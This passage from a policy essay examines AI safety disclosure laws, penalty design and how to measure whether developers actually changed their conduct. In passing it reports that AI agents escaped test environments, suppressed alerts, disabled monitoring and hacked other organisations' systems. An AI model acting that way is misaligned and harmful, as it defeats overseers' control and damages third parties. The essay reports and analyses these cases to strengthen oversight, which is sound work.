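Regulators have punished misleading environmental claims for longer, including in a case about allegedly falsified safety checks. In January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Three years later, the SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated audits of the dam, obtained fraudulent stability certificates, and assured investors in its sustainability reports that its dams met strict standards. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9m without admitting or denying the claims. The SEC could bring the case because Vale had made specific statements about inspections.

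DWS, the fund manager controlled by Deutsche Bank, claimed to consider environmental and social factors throughout its business. Its head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, said publicly after DWS dismissed her that this was untrue. The SEC fined DWS $19m in 2023 for not following its own policy on these factors. In 2025 Frankfurt prosecutors fined it another €25m, objecting to slogans such as the claim that sustainability was "an integral part of our DNA", which an American court would very probably have called puffery. Germany's approach makes it harder for a company to protect itself by being vague, but it leaves more to a prosecutor's opinion of what a slogan means.

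DWS became more careful about its words. It had reported €459bn of assets managed with these factors in mind for 2020. For 2021, after the accusations and a change of definition, it reported €115bn, or 75% less. Investors got a less misleading figure, but the new definition did not itself make DWS's funds greener.

Some companies respond to a standard for a claim by both dropping the claim and changing their behaviour. European regulators require a fund with a word like "sustainable" in its name to invest at least 80% of its money accordingly and avoid certain fossil fuel companies. Existing funds had until May 2025 to comply. The EU's markets authority, ESMA, later examined the largest fund managers' notices to investors. Nearly two-thirds of the funds had changed their names, usually by removing the word, and more than half had tightened their investment policies. The rule changed behaviour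 because it set a definite standard for a label the funds wanted to keep. A similar rule could specify what a developer must do before calling a model "independently tested".

Canada had less success. In June 2024 it began requiring companies to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business with an "internationally recognized methodology", which the law did not define. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers, promptly removed nearly everything from its website. In November 2025 the government proposed withdrawing parts of the law because, it said, the law had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. Removing any false claims helped readers, but they also lost accurate statements and had no way to tell which of the deleted claims were true.

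Studies give mixed evidence on whether shareholder lawsuits make companies disclose less. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) followed companies that faced 827 suits over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005. These companies provided less information afterwards, and there was no sign that its quality improved. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies published more forecasts and more voluntary reports after state laws made one type of suit harder to bring.

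By contrast, *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) examined three legal changes that altered the risk of securities class actions. Companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when the risk fell and more when it rose, probably because revealing bad news early reduces what a company can be sued for later. So the threat of a lawsuit can encourage or discourage disclosure, depending on whether the company expects to be sued for hiding something or for what it said. All three studies concern mostly financial information. A developer that reveals a safety failure gives evidence to victims as well as shareholders, so it has more reason to stay silent than a company with poor earnings.

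OpenAI's conduct since July doesn't fit either pattern neatly. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September the company had sent notices to 100 organisations that its models might have affected. It has also told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Yet the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. Duball also reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over confidential information they allegedly shared with outside evaluators. One had been its contact with METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Even if that is true, their colleagues may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything that a manager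 has not approved.

### Fines and revenue

Most penalties for misleading statements are too small to deter large companies. Each revenue figure below covers a full year shortly before the penalty.

| Case | Amount | Annual revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, SEC, 2019: described misuse of data as hypothetical | $100m | $55.8bn | 0.18% |
| Vale, SEC, 2023 | $55.9m | $43.8bn | 0.13% |
| Alphabet, investors, 2024 | $350m | $307bn | 0.11% |
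| Unisys, SEC, 2024 | $4m | $2.0bn | 0.20% |
| DWS, Frankfurt prosecutors, 2025 | €25m | €2.8bn | 0.9% |
| Facebook, FTC, 2019: broke an earlier order on privacy | $5bn | $55.8bn | 9% |

The amount in the last row is about fifty times the amount in the first, although Facebook paid both in the same month. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order forbidding further deception, and can then seek penalties for each violation of the order. Facebook had been under such an order since 2012. If the FTC's present inquiry ends in a settlement, the immediate payment may be trivial, but the order could expose the developer to large penalties for later misleading safety claims.

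State laws can also produce large sums even when the maximum penalty per violation is low. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, against SB 53's $1m, but a court can count every misleading brochure as a violation. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, whose marketing had played down the risks, a California appeals court in 2022 upheld penalties of $1,250 for each of 241,630 violations, or about $302m. Whoever drafts an AI disclosure rule should therefore define a violation as carefully as the fine. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18bn settlement over children's safety, so Florida and the other states may hope for an even larger sum.

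### Making an admission cheaper than silence

On 12 November a group of advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a court to halt development of more powerful models, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports. Much of their case consists of the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a prospectus amendment, filed two days earlier, in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than the whole insurance industry can cover. It also cites Dario Amodei's estimate of the odds of disaster.

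It is fair for the plaintiffs to object to a product that its own maker says may kill everyone. But if their suit succeeds, the next developer to write a prospectus will think harder about including such a warning. California's suit uses OpenAI's disclosures differently. Boone notes that it cites the company's October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which the state offers mainly to show that earlier assurances about monitoring were false. A developer can avoid that kind of claim by never giving the assurance or by correcting it early, and early correction is what the public needs.

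The cost of candour can be compared with the fine needed to overcome it. Suppose a developer's model escapes from a test and damages another company's systems (all figures are invented). Reporting this would cost the developer $15m in lost sales and another $15m in lawsuits that rely on the report. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out and costs it $100m, an expected loss of $10m. Silence is $20m cheaper. To make reporting the better choice, the fine for silence, *F*, must satisfy:

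0.1 × ($100m + *F*) > $30m

So the fine has to exceed $200m. If plaintiffs could not use the report in court, reporting would cost only $15m, and a fine above $50m would be enough. A legislature unwilling to impose a fine above $200m can get much of the same effect by barring plaintiffs from using the report as evidence.

Other industries already limit the legal risk of disclosing problems. Reports by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, cannot be used as evidence in suits for damages, although victims can prove the same facts from other records and witnesses. Pilots who accidentally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to NASA within ten days, unless a crime or an accident was involved. Under its audit policy, the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own checks, disclose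 it within 21 days and fix it, normally within 60. It can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

An AI rule could combine these. It would require developers to report a fixed list of facts, such as each escape from a test environment and each release that skipped a planned test, and a regulator could fine them for leaving an entry blank. That would address *Macquarie*, because silence on a listed item would be a violation whether or not investors could sue. A developer that reported an incident promptly and accurately would pay a reduced penalty or none, and plaintiffs could not use the report to prove their case. A developer that knowingly made a false entry would lose this protection and pay a fine set as a share of revenue, and the executive who signed the entry would be personally liable.

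The protection should apply to the report but not to the conduct it describes. Hugging Face, for example, should be able to claim compensation from OpenAI whether or not OpenAI was honest about the attack. The protection should also lapse if the developer doesn't fix what it has reported. Otherwise, a company could report the same weak sandbox truthfully and in detail every quarter and keep using it.

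## Measuring whether developers changed what they do

A developer can obey a disclosure rule without making anybody safer, so an evaluator has to measure its conduct using sources other than its disclosures. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as an "experiment" that can supply evidence for federal policy, but the law covers most of the leading American developers at once, so it provides neither the baseline nor the comparison group that an experiment needs.

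### Planning the evaluation

An evaluator can avoid the worst mistakes by settling five things early, ideally before the first reports arrive:

1. Choose the outcomes before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick whichever one happened to improve.
2. Collect figures from before the law looked likely. European companies changed their conduct years before their first reports under the 2014 directive, so the last year before a law takes effect may already include part of its effect. For SB 53, signed in September 2025, the baseline should go back at least to 2024.
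3. Keep the definitions fixed, or count under both the old and the new ones for a year if they change.
4. Compare the change with what happened to developers, models or kinds of safety work that the rule does not cover.
5. Investigate a sample of individual decisions to see whether the rule influenced them.

California may soon change what developers must report. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November for wider incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and emergency shutdown powers. Wider reporting would raise the number of reports even if developers behaved as before. Once the state can set standards and order shutdowns, it will be very hard to tell which improvements came from disclosure.

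Measuring a developer's compliance with its own safety framework can mislead, because the developer can rewrite the framework. If it promises outside experts 30 days for testing, gives them 20 and then lowers the promise to 15, it moves from violation to compliance without changing its testing. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks, using a language model for most of the coding. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, though this figure may be a little high because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Developers' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly describe 64% of material changes, or 30% under a more lenient standard. Evaluators should therefore compare a developer's conduct with its oldest promise as well as its current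 one.

### Five outcomes outside the text

| Outcome | Who holds the data | How a developer could game it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of testing before release | The developer, but outside testers know when they got access | Start the clock with an early version and keep training the model | Count only the days testers had the final version |
| Releases delayed or restricted | The developer's managers | Announce an early date it never expected to meet | Compare announced dates with internal schedules |
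| Safety staff and computing power | The developer's payroll and computing records | Relabel existing work as safety work | Examine a random sample of projects |
| Fixes after outside findings | Testers have the findings and the developer has the fixes | Fix the trivial faults, or block only the exact attack the testers used | Ask the testers to try variations |
| Serious incidents | The developer, the state and the victims | Monitor less, or classify incidents as minor | Compare the reports with what victims and researchers found |

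Most of these records are inside the company, so an evaluator needs either legal power to demand them or the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. New York's AI office might be able to require them under its rule-making powers.

Delays are the most visible of the five outcomes, but their causes are hard to identify. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August until it had stronger security controls. By the end of September, it had also paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). These changes in conduct were real and probably expensive, but they followed the attack on Hugging Face, which California said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. Anyone who only compared the number of delays before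 and after January 2026 would credit the law with decisions that OpenAI might well have made without it.

Spending on safety shows that a developer has given something up, which the text of a report cannot show, but it does not show that the spending improved safety. Evaluators should look at safety's share of total spending as well as the amount. If a developer uses 50% more computing power for safety while its total computing power doubles, a share that started at 4% falls to 3%.

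### Why more reported incidents may mean success

Suppose a rule makes developers safer and also more willing to report (the figures are invented):

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share reported | 20% | 60% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 48 |

Reports rise by 140% although incidents fall by 20%. A newspaper that saw only the last row would conclude the rule had failed. A developer that stopped monitoring its agents would produce fewer reports and more harm.

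Nobody can observe the first row directly, but an evaluator can estimate it when other people also discover incidents. Suppose victims, journalists and researchers find 30 incidents on their own after the rule takes effect, and 18 of those incidents also appear in developers' reports. This suggests that developers report 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, of all incidents, so their 48 reports imply a true total of 48 ÷ 0.6, or 80. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, then check how many in the next catch have marks.

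Outsiders discovered AI incidents on their own fairly often in 2026. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack on it before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. ABC News reports that Google disclosed only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, and that the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Education Department website.

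The estimate assumes that developers are as likely to report the incidents outsiders find as any others. They are probably more likely to report an incident once a victim or a journalist knows about it, in which case the estimate would overstate the share of incidents reported and understate the total number. California also plans to publish only anonymised totals, so outside researchers could not match its reports with their own list. The legislature could solve this by giving a few researchers confidential access to the reports.

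### Too few developers and too few incidents

There are far fewer AI developers to compare than there were companies in the carbon and mining studies, and each developer may have only a few serious incidents a year, so chance can easily hide a real effect or suggest one that doesn't exist.

Suppose that serious incidents across the industry fall from 20 in the year before a rule to 15 in the year after it. If incidents happen independently of one another, a yearly count typically varies by about the square root of its average. For the difference between two years, the typical variation is the square root of the two counts added together:

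√(20 + 15) = √35 ≈ 6

If the count fell from 20 in the year before the rule to 15 in the year after, the fall of 5 would be smaller than the variation of about 6 expected from chance alone. The count would have to fall to 9 to pass the usual 95% test. If it averaged 20 a year before the rule and 15 a year after, an evaluator would need about six years of data from each period to be reasonably sure of the improvement, and the models at the end would have little in common with those at the start.

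Even this is optimistic, because AI incidents are not always independent. The security company Irregular was running tests for several developers when the developers' models broke into other companies' systems. According to ABC News, Irregular said that Meta's incident involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. One contractor's mistake can therefore add several incidents to a year's total, and once it is corrected, the next year's drop can be wrongly credited to a law that has just taken effect.

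Difference-in-differences has a similar problem when there are few developers to compare. If a rule covers three developers and leaves out three others, the clearest possible result is that each covered developer improves more than any of the others. But there are 20 ways to divide six developers into two groups of three, so chance would produce this result one time in 20 even if the rule had no effect.

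Comparisons of a few AI models can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent trade-off between two safety tests across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

### Partial remedies

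Economists often measure a law's effect by comparing places where it started at different times. The American AI laws also start at different times, but they cover largely the same developers. The dates can still help separate the effects of different duties. If developers start fixing outside findings much faster in early 2028, while their testing times stay the same, the Illinois audits are a plausible cause.

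An evaluator could also compare developers just above the $500m revenue threshold with those just below it, which should be alike in most other ways. There may be no developers that close to the threshold, because so few train models large enough to be covered. An evaluator could instead follow one developer as its revenue crosses the threshold. But a company that grows from $300m to $900m in a year also hires staff, gains customers and attracts reporters, any of which might change how it tests its models.

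The hardest measurement problem is that one state's law can change a developer's conduct everywhere. A developer normally sells the same model in California and Texas, so any extra testing for California also protects Texans. Comparing the two states would therefore show no effect even if the law worked well. Comparing developers the law covers with those it doesn't fails in the same way if the second group copies the first.

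It may be more useful to compare different kinds of testing within one developer. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk and not, for example, billing errors by a customer service agent. If a developer spends more time testing for catastrophic risks after the law while its other testing stays the same, the law is a more likely cause than a general increase in caution. If the other testing falls, the developer may only have moved staff from one kind of testing to the other.

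A regulator can also choose at random which releases outsiders will re-test and compare them with the rest, much as the Gujarat researchers chose which readings to re-check. Developers release several models a year, so comparing releases gives more observations than comparing companies. But a developer that learns a better method on one model will probably use it on the next, which would make the re-testing look less useful than it was.

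Case studies are better suited to a small industry. The evaluator starts with a decision, such as OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, and reconstructs who raised the concern, when, and what the managers discussed. An email saying the company cannot release the model until it finishes a test its framework requires would be strong evidence that the law mattered, while a delay planned before the bill existed would be strong evidence that it did not. The evaluator should choose the cases in advance, for instance by taking every major release in a given year, because developers asked to suggest cases will choose ones that make them look good.

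### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

Given these difficulties, it is tempting to skip the developers and measure their models. Developers already publish scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. But a better score may mean only that the model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed how a developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety by reporting such scores. Their method has three steps:

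1. Collect many models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put the tests on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of these scores that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. This gives each model a single capability score. For the 26 chat models in the study, it captured about 71% of all the variation in the ability tests.
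3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then, when there are no ties:

correlation = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 by safety. Two models' ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. Someone who knew only the models' capability ranks could closely predict their safety ranks.

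Ren and colleagues arranged every score so that higher meant safer. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get past safeguards | −0.31 |
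| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it studied were closely tied to general capability and computing power. A developer could improve its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, even as that model became more useful to someone making a weapon. The safety benefit may still be real, since more capable models may make fewer careless mistakes. But models would have improved on these benchmarks after 2026 whether or not any disclosure law had passed.

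The models in that study, such as Llama 3, are now outdated, but newer work finds that the problem persists. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues examined whether 445 benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Some benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks on the same subject. One of them, the accuracy score on a bias test called BBQ, behaved more like a reasoning test, yet it is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

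Tests of refusal were an exception. Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise its refusal score by making its model less helpful. Separate benchmarks measure refusals of harmless requests, and readers would need both scores to notice.

The scoring formula also affects whether a developer appears to have improved. Wang and colleagues examined a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models. A second measure, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, while a third had a correlation of only 0.16. If a rule lets developers choose the formula, they can choose one whose score will improve as their models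 gain general knowledge, even if they do no more work on safety.

An evaluator can partly correct for capability by measuring how much a safety score improved beyond what capability predicts. If a score rises from 60 to 72 after a law takes effect, and the earlier trend predicts 70 for equally capable models, only 2 of the 12 points need another explanation. Even those 2 points describe behaviour in a test, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) emphasises that safety also depends on who uses a system and where. Benchmark scores can therefore supplement the five outcomes but not replace them.

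### Signs to look for

No single sign is conclusive, but a developer will find it harder to fake several of those in the left column at once.

| The rule is changing conduct | The rule is changing only text |
|---|---|
| Outside testers get more days with the final version of each model | The framework says more about outside testing, but testers get no more time |
| Internal records show that safety findings delayed or restricted releases | The developer announces delays but releases models as fast as before |
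| Safety work gets a larger share of staff and computing power | The same people do the same work under new titles |
| Weaknesses stay fixed when outsiders try new attacks | The developer lists fixes that nobody outside can test |
| Reports rise while victims and researchers find fewer incidents | Reports fall while victims and researchers find as many incidents as before |
| Safety scores improve among equally capable models | Safety scores rise only as fast as capability |
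| The developer does more than its earlier promises required | The developer keeps its promises after weakening them |
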